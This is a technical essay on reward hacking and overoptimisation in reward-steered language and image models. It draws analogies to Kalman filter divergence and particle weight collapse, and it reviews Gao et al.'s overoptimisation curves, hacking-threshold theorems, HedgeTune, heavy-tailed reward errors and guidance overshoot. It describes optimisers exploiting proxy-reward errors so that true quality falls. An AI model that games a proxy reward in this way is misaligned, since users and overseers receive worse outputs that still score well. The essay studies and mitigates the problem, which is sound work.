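A reward can be right on average over the base model's outputs and still be too high for the outputs that steering selects. Write the score of an output as S = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is an error. Outputs get high scores by being good or by being overrated, so picking high scores picks positive errors. If V and X are independent and Gaussian, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality at score s as

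E[V | S = s] = E[V] + (s − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The last factor is the Kalman gain P/(P + R), with the score treated as the measurement. If quality and error have equal variance, half of a score's excess over the average is error. For example, when both have variance 1, the best of 100 outputs scores about 3.5 above average, but its quality is only about 1.8 above average.

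A weather filter compares every ensemble member with the same thermometer reading, so selecting among members does not make the reading's error any larger. In steering, the reward's error differs from candidate to candidate, and the sampler favors candidates whose error is large and positive.

Selecting for errors moves the outputs further from the base model than necessary, but it doesn't necessarily make them worse. The tilt factor is exp(λV) × exp(λX), where V is true quality and X is the error. If V and X are independent under the base model, averaging over the errors multiplies the weight of every quality level by the same constant. As long as that constant is finite, exact tilting by the flawed score gives the same distribution of quality as tilting by true quality at the same λ. With unit variances and λ = 1, average quality and average error each rise by 1, and the KL divergence from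 the base model is 1 instead of the 0.5 that an error-free score would give. For quality to fall, the errors must depend on quality or have tails so heavy that the constant is infinite.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

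Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and α and β are fitted constants. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, so best-of-N stops being better than no optimisation at four times the KL divergence at the peak.

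The running example comes close to this ratio. The KL divergence is 0.66 at the best steering strength, and steering becomes worse than no steering at 2.66. This is because shifting a unit Gaussian by m gives a divergence of m²/2, so d is proportional to m, and the squared distance from the best output is quadratic in m. A misplaced peak is therefore enough to produce the best-of-N curve.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to optimisation moving outputs away from the data used to train the proxy. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy rewards length even past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and so a slower decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold standard was also a model, so the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

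*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy for ordinary best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says more generally that strong optimisation amplifies small imperfections in a proxy.

### When a decline is certain

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked when this decline must happen for methods that leave the model unchanged. They considered methods with one setting, such as N in best-of-N, where raising the setting increases both the average proxy reward and the divergence from the base model. Reward hacking occurs if true reward declines once the setting passes some value, which they called the hacking threshold. In the running example, the threshold is λ ≈ 0.39.

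To simplify the analysis, they replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's outputs. Best-of-N then has density N u^(N−1) on the interval from 0 to 1. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- Raising the setting shifts probability towards higher scores, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with the score.
- The derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting also increases with the score. For best-of-N it is 1/N + log u.
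- The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

From these conditions, they conclude that average true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. The pattern depends on whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy at the bottom and top of the ranking. Improvement followed by decline requires true reward to rise with the proxy at the bottom and fall at the top.

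The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose true quality is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and in the top 1 percent, and 0 everywhere else. This example meets all of the theorem's three conditions, and the average quality of best-of-N is 0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.99^N. That average rises to 0.63 at N = 3, falls to 0.29 at N = 25, and then climbs towards 1, so it has two turning points.

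*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that covers this case. As N grows, the average quality of best-of-N has no more turning points than the curve of true quality against proxy rank. If that curve has a single peak and falls at the highest proxy ranks, average quality is certain to decline once N is large enough, but it may never improve first, because the best N may be 1. This happens in the version of the running example where users prefer −1. Quality rises with the score among the worst-scoring outputs, but steering does harm from the start.

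### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a sampler, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 outputs, and returns the one with the highest score. The probability that all of them fall below percentile u is u × exp(−μ(1 − u)), and differentiating this gives the density

(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)).

The exponential factor is a tilt in u, and the factor in front of it changes slowly. At the same average reward, Best-of-Poisson diverges from the base model by at most 0.007 more than the tilted distribution does.

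This result applies to rewards expressed as percentiles. Like best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson depends only on how the reward ranks the samples, so it can replace tilting by percentile but not tilting by the original score.

The tuning algorithm HedgeTune searches for the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. It multiplies each output's true reward by the derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting, averages the products under the sampler's distribution, and finds the setting where that average is zero. For an exact tilt, this happens where true reward and proxy reward are uncorrelated among the steered outputs. In the running example, their covariance is zero at λ = 9/23 (about 0.39), the same optimum as before.

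In a toy test with proxy reward u and true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the average true reward of best-of-N is 0.19 at N = 1, peaks at 0.68 for N = 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 by N = 80. HedgeTune found the thresholds for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson exactly. Unlike with those two methods, the true reward under soft best-of-N is not guaranteed to have a single peak, and HedgeTune's search was less stable there.

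Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and scored them with a reward model. They treated these scores as the true reward and built a proxy that agreed with them except at the top, where it reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 percent, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. The experiment shows that tuning λ works when hacking is present, but the researchers had built the hacking into the proxy.

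They also trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model, and in some runs they corrupted a quarter of the labels. They tested the proxies on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. With some proxies, the larger model's score rose and then fell as steering increased, and tuning kept the sampler near the peak. Other proxies conflicted with the larger model from the start, so the best setting for them was λ = 0, or no steering.

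HedgeTune needs both proxy and true scores for a set of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores once, from a stronger language model or a reward model too slow for routine use. Any mistakes the stronger judge shares with the proxy will go unnoticed. The labelled set must also cover the top of the ranking, since at N = 64 about half of the outputs best-of-N selects come from the top 1 percent. Gui and colleagues show that if two rewards differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, best-of-N gives nearly the same results with either until N approaches 1/δ. So even if the true score keeps rising with N when measured on 1,000 outputs, it could fall by N = 10,000.

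### Heavy-tailed errors

Occasionally a weather report is badly wrong, for instance because someone mistyped a digit. The Gaussian update has no protection against such errors, so a reading of 40 instead of 4 would move the running example's mean from 2 to 20. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For a heavy-tailed error X, the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. The normalising constant Z is then infinite too, so there is no tilted distribution to sample from.

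*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some distributions have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero, so they incur almost no KL penalty. The construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

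Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, so that its average is 1.5. Increasing the probability of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand raises the average to 16.5, yet the divergence from the original distribution is only 0.02. The other 999 outputs in a thousand follow nearly the same distribution as before. If true quality has light tails, its average therefore barely changes, and the extra reward is almost entirely error.

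A real model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so Z is finite and the tilted distribution exists. A single overrated output can still hold most of the probability. If the base model produces an output once in a trillion draws, tilting makes it more likely than all the others combined when λ times its reward is about 28 higher than λ times theirs. An exact sampler would then return it most of the time, while best-of-N with a thousand draws would almost never draw it.

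Kwa and colleagues state that, for independent, light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality is unbounded. This holds for Gaussian errors but not for every light-tailed distribution. If the error X has a Laplace distribution with scale b, its tails are exponential and the average of exp(λX) is finite only for λ below 1/b, so quality can improve only as far as a tilt of strength 1/b allows. Gui and colleagues find the same ceiling for best-of-N when quality is bounded. As N grows, average quality approaches the maximum with Gaussian errors, plateaus with Laplace errors, and eventually returns to the base model's average with heavy-tailed errors.

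Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality V follows N(0, 1), and the error has mean zero at every quality level, with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Almost all very high scores then go to mediocre outputs. Under exact tilting, averaging over a Gaussian error of variance σ² multiplies an output's weight by exp(λ²σ²/2). At λ = 2, an average output (V = 0) gets a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, from its error, while an excellent one (V = 3) gets e⁶, or about 400, from its quality. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error variance is largest for poor outputs, best-of-N can do worse than choosing at random, even with Gaussian errors.

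Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 model-written texts with one of them, Starling 7B. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored only 1.9 above the average, and a chat model would generate it with a log-probability of about −1,340, so it would matter only for λ near 700. They conclude that heavy tails probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, and suggest that the errors depend on quality instead.

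In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the score distribution for each prompt and select more cautiously when its tail is heavy. Their rewards are bounded, and by "heavy" they mean that many outputs score near the maximum, so their result does not test the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. The score distribution alone also cannot show whether high-scoring outputs are good. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict which reward models would fail in best-of-N, the spread of the top scores predicted failure poorly. The true quality of the top-scoring outputs predicted it well, as did the reward model's overall ranking accuracy.

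The test covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them coding tasks, the top-ranked eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, results were best at N = 2, and correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three other models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, picking a program at random was better than picking the highest-scoring one.

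## What is filter divergence, and does a steered model suffer from it?

In filter divergence, a data assimilation system's estimate drifts away from the true state of the atmosphere while the system computes only a small uncertainty for that estimate. This can happen even when the observations are good. *Adaptive covariance inflation in the ensemble Kalman filter by Gaussian scale mixtures* (Raanes, Bocquet and Carrassi, 2019) defines it as an actual error far larger than the forecast variance implies. Reward hacking looks similar in a model's outputs, which cluster tightly in the wrong place.

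### A filter that assumes a fixed state

Suppose a quantity starts at 0 and rises by d at every step, while the filter assumes it never changes. Every reading equals the truth exactly, to isolate the effect of this wrong assumption, but the filter still allows for an error variance of R in each reading. The filter's initial estimate is 0, with variance P = R.

Precisions add, so after n readings the precision is (n + 1)/R and the variance is R/(n + 1). The starting estimate and the n readings all have the same precision, so the estimate is the plain average of 0, d, 2d and so on up to nd, which is nd/2. The truth is at nd, so the error is nd/2.

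With d = 0.1 and R = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Readings, n | Gain | Truth | Estimate | Error | Computed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

After 100 perfect readings, the estimate is off by 50 of its own standard deviations. The latest reading alone would have given the right answer, but the filter closes only 1 percent of the gap between its estimate and that reading. At step n, this gap, called the innovation, is (n + 1)d/2, and the gain is 1/(n + 1). The estimate therefore always moves by d/2, half as fast as the truth, while its computed variance keeps shrinking.

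### Small ensembles and missing physics

The drifting example is linear, and Raanes and colleagues note that a linear filter can diverge only because of an external error, such as the unmodelled drift. With a nonlinear, chaotic model, a filter can diverge even when the model's equations are correct, because an ensemble of limited size gives an inaccurate estimate of the forecast variance.

These misjudgements do not cancel, because underestimating P lowers the analysis variance by more than overestimating P by the same amount raises it. Suppose the true P and R are both 1, so the correct analysis variance is 0.5, and the ensemble's estimate of P is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but the resulting analysis variances are 0.33 and 0.60, which average 0.47. With 40 members the effect can be small. In a one-variable test by Raanes and colleagues, the long-run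 average of the analysis variance was 0.98 where the correct value was 1.

They also argue that, contrary to common belief, this bias need not shrink the ensemble to a point over many cycles. A smaller variance lowers the gain, and a lower gain removes less variance at the next update, so the bias levels off. In a chaotic system, however, an ensemble that starts with too little spread may also spread out too little during the forecast. The next update then corrects the ensemble too weakly, and the shortage of spread can worsen over successive cycles.

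A filter has a more severe problem when its ensemble has no more members than there are directions in which errors grow. The ensemble then can't represent all of those directions, and the filter will almost surely diverge unless it limits correlations between distant places. Deliberately enlarging the ensemble's spread, called covariance inflation, can't help in that case because it only stretches the ensemble along directions it already covers. Inflation is the usual precaution in most other cases, as *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers* describes.

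### Estimates that run to infinity

In ordinary divergence, the estimate is a plausible but wrong state of the atmosphere. In catastrophic divergence, the estimated values grow until they exceed what the computer can represent, although the true state stays within bounds. *Data assimilation for high dimensional nonlinear forecast problems* (Kelly, Majda and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the Lorenz-96 test model, with 40 variables arranged in a ring and readings from every fifth one.

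The mechanism is easier to follow in a five-variable version, which Gottwald and Majda (2013) used in *A mechanism for catastrophic filter divergence in data assimilation for sparse observation networks*. They ran an ensemble of six and observed one variable with an error variance of 0.01, much smaller than the model's natural variance of about 34. In the run they describe, the filter followed the truth closely until time 55. For the next few time units, it produced realistic states that were unrelated to the truth, about as far from it as two randomly chosen states would be from each other. The estimates blew up at about time 62.

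The trouble comes from the way the update corrects variables that no instrument observes. If the observed variable has sample variance P₁₁ and sample covariance P₁₂ with an unobserved one, the unobserved variable moves by

P₁₂/(P₁₁ + R) × innovation.

Six members tend to line up along the few directions in which errors grow fastest. During the period of good tracking they spanned only about two directions, while the model's typical states fill a space of dimension about 4. P₁₁ is then too small and P₁₂ can be much too large. If P₁₁ = 0.01 and P₁₂ = 0.05, an innovation of 0.2 shifts the unobserved variable by 0.01 when R = 1, but by 0.5 when R = 0.01. Corrections as large as the second can put the analysis in a state the real system never reaches. The model then moves back towards realistic states so fast that its numerical time steps become unstable.

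Several of the experiments support this account. Blow-ups were most frequent at an observation-error variance of about 0.025 and faded out by about 2, whereas ordinary divergence gets worse with noisier observations. They became rarer with shorter time steps and did not occur with an ensemble of 400, which is impractically large. The waiting times suggested that a blow-up was equally likely to start at every assimilation step, however long the filter had run. Gottwald and Majda also report, from a colleague's experience, that weather models have blown up when forecasters set the observation-error variance too low.

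Shorter time steps reduce the problem, but numerical integration is not its only cause. Kelly and colleagues show this with a two-variable model that has no time steps. The model rotates and shrinks each point, then rounds it to a grid, so on its own it pulls distant points back towards the origin. Suppose the truth is at the origin and two ensemble members are at (x, ε) and (x, −ε), with ε small. One instrument measures x, and another measures x/ε² + y.

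1. Both members have the same x, so the ensemble has no spread in that direction and the update cannot correct x, although x is wrong.
2. The forecast for the second instrument is about x/ε², and the actual reading is near zero. The update assigns this entire mismatch to y.
3. The gain for y is 2ε²/(1 + 2ε²), so y moves by about −2x. The members were a distance |x| from the truth and are now about 2.2|x| away.
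4. Rotation and rounding return them to an arrangement of the original shape, further out, and the cycle repeats.

They prove that for any probability below one, the parameters can be chosen so that the ensemble grows exponentially with at least that probability. Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015) conclude in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation* that the update step plays a crucial part in the divergence, because it magnifies a small error in an observed variable and imposes it on an unobserved one. Sparse observations contribute to the problem by leaving more variables unobserved. In a companion paper, *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters*, they prove that the ensemble stays bounded if the instruments observe every variable and the model dissipates energy strongly enough.

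Best-of-N cannot fail like this, because it returns only outputs that the base model generated. Ensemble Kalman guidance is more at risk, because it moves particles along correlations estimated from a small population. A strong reward on one property could therefore push unscored properties to values the base model would never produce. Whether the particles would then diverge depends on how the denoising network handles inputs unlike its training data.

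### The reversal of trust

In the drifting example, the forecast is wrong and the readings are right, but the gain falls to 0.01 when it should be close to 1, so the filter gives too little weight to the readings. Reward hacking is the opposite error, in which the gain is too high and the base model gets too little weight. In the running example, the base model is a sensible starting point and the reward is wrong, yet at λ = 1 the gain is 0.5, when 0.28 would bring the outputs closest to what users want.

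The steered model and the drifting filter both become falsely confident. At λ = 4 the tilted distribution has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the best output, at 1, is almost five standard deviations from the mean. Raising λ further moves the mean away from 1 and narrows the distribution, and more readings have the same effect on the drifting filter.

Under the broad definition of Raanes and colleagues, a hacked model has diverged, but the usual mechanism of filter divergence does not explain why. A filter can also rely too much on its measurements, as a hacked model relies too much on its reward. *Particle Filters*, a tutorial, lists among the main causes of divergence a measurement noise set far below its real level. Particles near the truth then get very low likelihoods whenever a reading contains a normal amount of noise, and resampling removes them. An overconfident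 reward does the same to good outputs that it underrates. Steering can also fail the way filters usually do, if a reliable reward is applied so weakly that a poor base model still determines the outputs.

### Overshoot with a correct reward

The sampler can also cause tightly clustered outputs. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculated how far the result of practical gradient guidance differs from the tilted distribution in a case where the exact answer is known. Their base model is Gaussian with variance σ, and their reward is −(x − a)². This reward lacks the running example's factor of ½, so their λ has the same effect as 2λ there.

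Exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ) of the way to the peak a and reduces the variance from σ to σ/(1 + 2λσ). This fraction is called the pull. At λσ = 1, the pull is 0.67 and the variance is 0.33σ.

A practical sampler estimates the Doob h-function from k simulated outputs. With k = 1 the logarithm in the guidance formula cancels the exponential, so the guidance is simply the gradient of λ times the reward of one simulated output. The errors of individual simulations average out over many small denoising steps, but a systematic bias remains. Dandapanthula and Boffi derive a pull of

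√(πλσ) × exp(−λσ) × erfi(√(λσ)), where erfi(z) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᶻ exp(s²) ds,

and a variance of σ exp(−2λσ). At λσ = 1 the pull is 1.08 and the variance 0.135σ. The average output therefore lands beyond the reward's peak, which exact tilting can never cause, and the outputs have less than half the correct variance.

In the running example with λ = 1, one-sample guidance produces a mean of 2.90 and a variance of 0.37, while the exact values are 2 and 0.5. At λ = 2, it produces a mean of 4.30, which is past the reward's peak at 4, while the exact mean is 2.67.

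Exact guidance divides the pull at each moment by one plus 2λ times the variance still to come. One-sample guidance and the shortcut of scoring the predicted final output both leave out that variance, and they give the same correction on average for a quadratic reward and a Gaussian base model. A related method, flow map reward guidance, follows a single deterministic completion instead of a random one. By Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas, it has a pull of 0.96 and a variance of only 0.002 at λ = σ = 1.

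Another approximation offsets part of the overshoot. The exact formula requires the finished output to be independent of the noise from which generation starts, but the noise schedule that guarantees this is numerically unstable near the start. Practical schedules leave some dependence, which makes the pull too weak and the variance too large, and none of them gives exactly the tilted distribution.

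### The slow gain from more samples

Simulating more outputs reduces the bias slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the distribution with k samples stays within a constant times √(log k) of the one-sample distribution, so doubling the limit at k = 8 requires 8⁴ = 4,096 samples. This is only an upper limit on the improvement, and its constant depends on the problem, so it does not give the number of samples a particular task needs. In their test on a single Gaussian, raising k made no visible difference.

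They propose changing the reward strength during generation instead. For a base model with variance σ² (here σ is the standard deviation), the damped strength is

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ × remaining variance), with remaining variance σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²),

where t runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished sample. In the running example's units this is 1/(R + remaining variance), so damping amounts to adding the uncertainty of the unfinished output to the observation-error variance. The strength rises from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end. At the state where the shortcut gave 2.00, the remaining variance is 0.5 and the damped strength is 0.67, which gives the correct 1.33.

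For a Gaussian base model with equal variance in every direction, the schedule recovers exact guidance without extra simulations. A lower constant strength does not recover exact guidance, since reducing λ to 0.61 in the running example brings the one-sample mean down to 2 but gives a variance of 0.54 instead of 0.5. Real models have no single known variance, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat σ as a setting to tune.

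### Choosing between separate modes

Damping fixes the behaviour within one mode (a cluster of similar outputs), but it does not help the sampler choose between modes. For example, the base model might reach a distant mode from some noisy state only once in 1,000 completions, while the scaled reward λr is 10 units higher in that mode. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the mode would account for about 96 percent of h, and exact guidance would pull strongly towards it. But eight simulated completions would all miss it 99 percent of the time.

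Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a starker result for a base model with two equal modes, placed symmetrically about zero. The reward is lower by a fixed amount Δ for negative outputs. Exact tilting puts a fraction 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)) of outputs in the positive mode. Guidance puts half of them there for any finite k, because the reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Generating n guided outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the fraction to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. In their simulation, one-sample guidance found the positive mode 50.2 percent of the time and best-of-eight found it 99.6 percent of the time.

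A flat reward is an extreme case. With a smooth reward centred near one mode, guidance favoured that mode, and selection strengthened this effect. On a two-dimensional checkerboard, also with a smooth reward, guidance placed too few samples near the peak. Combining damping with best-of-n came closer to the exact tilt.

### Image experiments

Dandapanthula and Boffi then steered FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how much brighter the image was inside a circle at the top right than elsewhere. Undamped guidance removed the welder the prompt asked for, while damped guidance brightened the circle and kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance removed an artist and the candles from one scene and the orange from a fox's fur. Damped guidance kept all three and still made the images very blue.

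They also used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences. With undamped guidance, an image of an archaeologist was missing a brush, and an image of a miner was not split into two halves as instructed. Damping corrected both errors. Across these comparisons, damping did at least as well as averaging eight samples, with an eighth of the computation per step.

These comparisons show that changing the sampler can restore content that a crude reward seemed to have destroyed. They are weaker evidence that damping brings the images closer to the tilted distribution, which nobody can compute for FLUX. Each condition had four images, and the damping setting varied between prompts. The sampler also rescaled the guidance gradient to a fixed length, which itself has a slight damping effect.

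In a test with 20 images per condition, the prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", and a vision-language model estimated the probability that the sign was clear.

| Method | Average probability | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one sample | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight samples | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance, one sample | 0.83 | 0.91 |

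Dandapanthula and Boffi describe undamped guidance as hacking this reward, but the guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise, so the sampler failed to optimise the reward at all. Selecting among 16 images made more difference than any form of guidance, although the same vision-language model both chose the winners and graded them.

### Calibrated guidance

*Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra computation can repair the common methods that average over simulated outputs, but that other approximations remain wrong however much computation they receive.

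One of these is the shortcut that scores only the average finished output. In the running example, a state of 8 with noise variance 1 has an average finished output of 4, the reward's peak, so the shortcut assigns it the maximum likelihood of 1. But the actual completions have a variance of 0.5 around 4, so their average likelihood is 0.82. Geyfman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some error of this kind exists whenever the likelihood has a maximum and is not constant. Approximating the completions by a Gaussian can also fail, for instance when the base model has two modes.

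They found a separate error in how developers adjust the reward strength. Developers usually multiply the guidance gradient by a factor λ, but the correct procedure is to raise the likelihood to the power λ before averaging over completions. At the running example's state of 0 with noise variance 1, the exact correction is 1.33 for λ = 1 and 2.00 for λ = 2, whereas doubling the gradient gives 2.67. The same problem affects classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without a prompt.

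Their alternative simulates K finished outputs from the current noisy state, weights each by its likelihood, and steers towards the weighted average. It needs no derivative of the reward. They also tried differentiating the averaged likelihood, the same K-sample estimate that Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed, and found it noisier.

To test calibration, Geyfman and colleagues used five inference problems with known posteriors and trained a classifier to distinguish each method's samples from correct ones. A score of 0.5 means the classifier is guessing, and 1 means it is always right. With the best settings for each method, the derivative-free version averaged 0.53 and the version with derivatives averaged 0.68. Diffusion posterior sampling, a popular method that uses the average-output shortcut, scored 0.80. The existing guidance methods generally did not improve with more computation. These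 problems had simple priors that let the researchers draw completions exactly, so the comparison leaves out errors from a trained model.

They also reconstructed black-hole images from simulated radio-telescope data. Reconstruction quality, measured as the signal-to-noise ratio against a reference image, rose from 25.4 decibels with 128 completions per step to 27.1 with 65,536. Diffusion posterior sampling reached 25.9 in 24 seconds, while the 27.1 result took about six hours per image. This ratio measures closeness to one reference image and does not test whether the spread of the samples is right.

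The method also requires the base model to produce some outputs that score well under the likelihood. If these are so rare that no completion reaches them, methods that over-optimise may do better on the task. Geyfman and colleagues accept that bias may not matter when users only want an attractive image, but consider calibration essential in science.

### What over-concentration reveals about the reward

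Dandapanthula and Boffi use "reward hacking" for any over-optimisation that reduces fidelity to the base model, even if the reward is right. In the usual sense, reward hacking requires true quality to fall. The two senses differ in the running example when λ = 1 and users want x = 1.

| Reward's peak | Sampler | Mean | Variance | Expected squared distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | Exact | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
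| 1 (correct) | One-sample guidance | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 4 (wrong) | Exact | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 (wrong) | One-sample guidance | 2.90 | 0.37 | 3.97 |

With the correct reward, overshooting reduces variety but brings the outputs closer to what users want. Overshooting would still be an error if the samples were meant to represent uncertainty, as they are in a weather forecast. With the wrong reward, the same overshoot raises the average measured reward from −2.25 to −0.79 but leaves the outputs farther from what users want than the unsteered model's, whose expected squared distance is 2.

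One-sample guidance gives a variance of 0.37 whether the reward peaks at 1 or at 4, while exact sampling gives 0.50 in both cases. So outputs more concentrated than the tilted distribution indicate a biased sampler, but they do not by themselves prove that the reward is wrong.

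## Why do particle populations collapse, and what does an overconfident reward add?

Particle methods can also return tightly clustered outputs because almost all the weight has landed on one particle. This is called weight collapse, and it makes a population of hundreds about as informative as a single sample. Particle filters interest forecasters because, unlike the ensemble Kalman filter, they don't assume Gaussian distributions. But on large geophysical models they collapse after a few rounds of observations, sometimes after one. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) explained why in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*.

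### How one particle takes all the weight

Suppose d instruments each measure a different variable, with independent errors. A particle's log-likelihood is then a sum of d terms. For large d, these sums are roughly Gaussian across the particles, with a variance τ² that grows in proportion to d. The highest log-likelihood among N particles exceeds the second highest by about τ/√(2 log N), and the exponential of this gap is the ratio of the two particles' weights. The gap grows as √d when instruments are added, but shrinks only as 1/√(log N) when particles are added.

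In simulations by Bengtsson and colleagues, the largest weight still moved towards one as the number of variables rose from 10 to 100, even though the number of particles rose from 316 to 100,000. Heavy-tailed instrument errors, which penalise distant particles less, slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Slivinski and Snyder (2016), in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, give the relation for large τ as

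average of (1/largest weight) − 1 ≈ √(2 log N)/τ.

With τ = 20 and 100 particles, the largest weight is about 0.87. If τ doubles, keeping the largest weight at 0.87 takes 100⁴ particles, or 100 million, because log N must grow in proportion to τ². The number of particles needed therefore grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood.

The best-known example has 200 independent variables of variance 1, each observed with an error of variance 1. The 2008 paper *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* concludes from simulations that a particle filter needs at least 10¹¹ members for this example. In Slivinski and Snyder's formula, each variable adds 2.5 to τ² on average, so τ² = 500. Since exp(500) is about 10²¹⁷, far more than 10¹¹, the theory predicts how fast the required number of members grows but not the number.

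Dimension affects collapse only through this variance. In *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) define an effective dimension as the sum, over all observed directions, of the forecast variance divided by the observation-error variance. If this sum stays finite as the number of variables grows, the weights do not collapse. For example, collapse would be easy to avoid in a model with a billion variables and one ordinary thermometer. They also find that raising the likelihood to a fixed power below one does not prevent collapse as the effective dimension grows.

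### The price of an overconfident reward

In steering, the log-weight of a finished output is λ times its reward, so τ is λ times the standard deviation of the reward among base-model outputs. The length of the text does not enter separately. If the scaled reward is Gaussian, the weight w = exp(λr) has a mean proportional to exp(τ²/2) and a mean square proportional to exp(2τ²). For a large population, the effective sample size as a fraction of N is

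(mean of w)² / (mean of w²) = exp(τ²)/exp(2τ²) = exp(−τ²).

| τ | Effective fraction, exp(−τ²) | exp(KL divergence) = exp(τ²/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 55 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,100 | 90 |

An overconfident reward directly causes collapse. If a strength that matches the reward's accuracy gives τ = 1.5, doubling that strength raises τ to 3 and cuts the effective fraction from 1 in 9.5 to 1 in 8,100, even though the ranking of the outputs stays the same.

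The last column gives a more lenient standard. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate weighted averages take roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target from the distribution that supplies the samples. The two standards differ because the mean square of the weights depends on very rare outputs, a sensitivity that *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) also describes. At τ = 3, most of the mean square comes from outputs about six standard deviations above the average score, and the base model exceeds that level about once in a billion draws. A population of 1,000 almost never contains such an output, so its measured effective sample size, which can never be below 1, is higher than the 0.12 that the formula gives.

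Errors in the reward also reduce the effective number of particles. With the earlier score S = V + X, where quality V and error X are independent and each have variance 1, the error does not lower the quality that exact tilting achieves. But in a particle method, the variance of both terms makes the weights more uneven. At λ = 2, the effective fraction of particles is 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 55 without the error.

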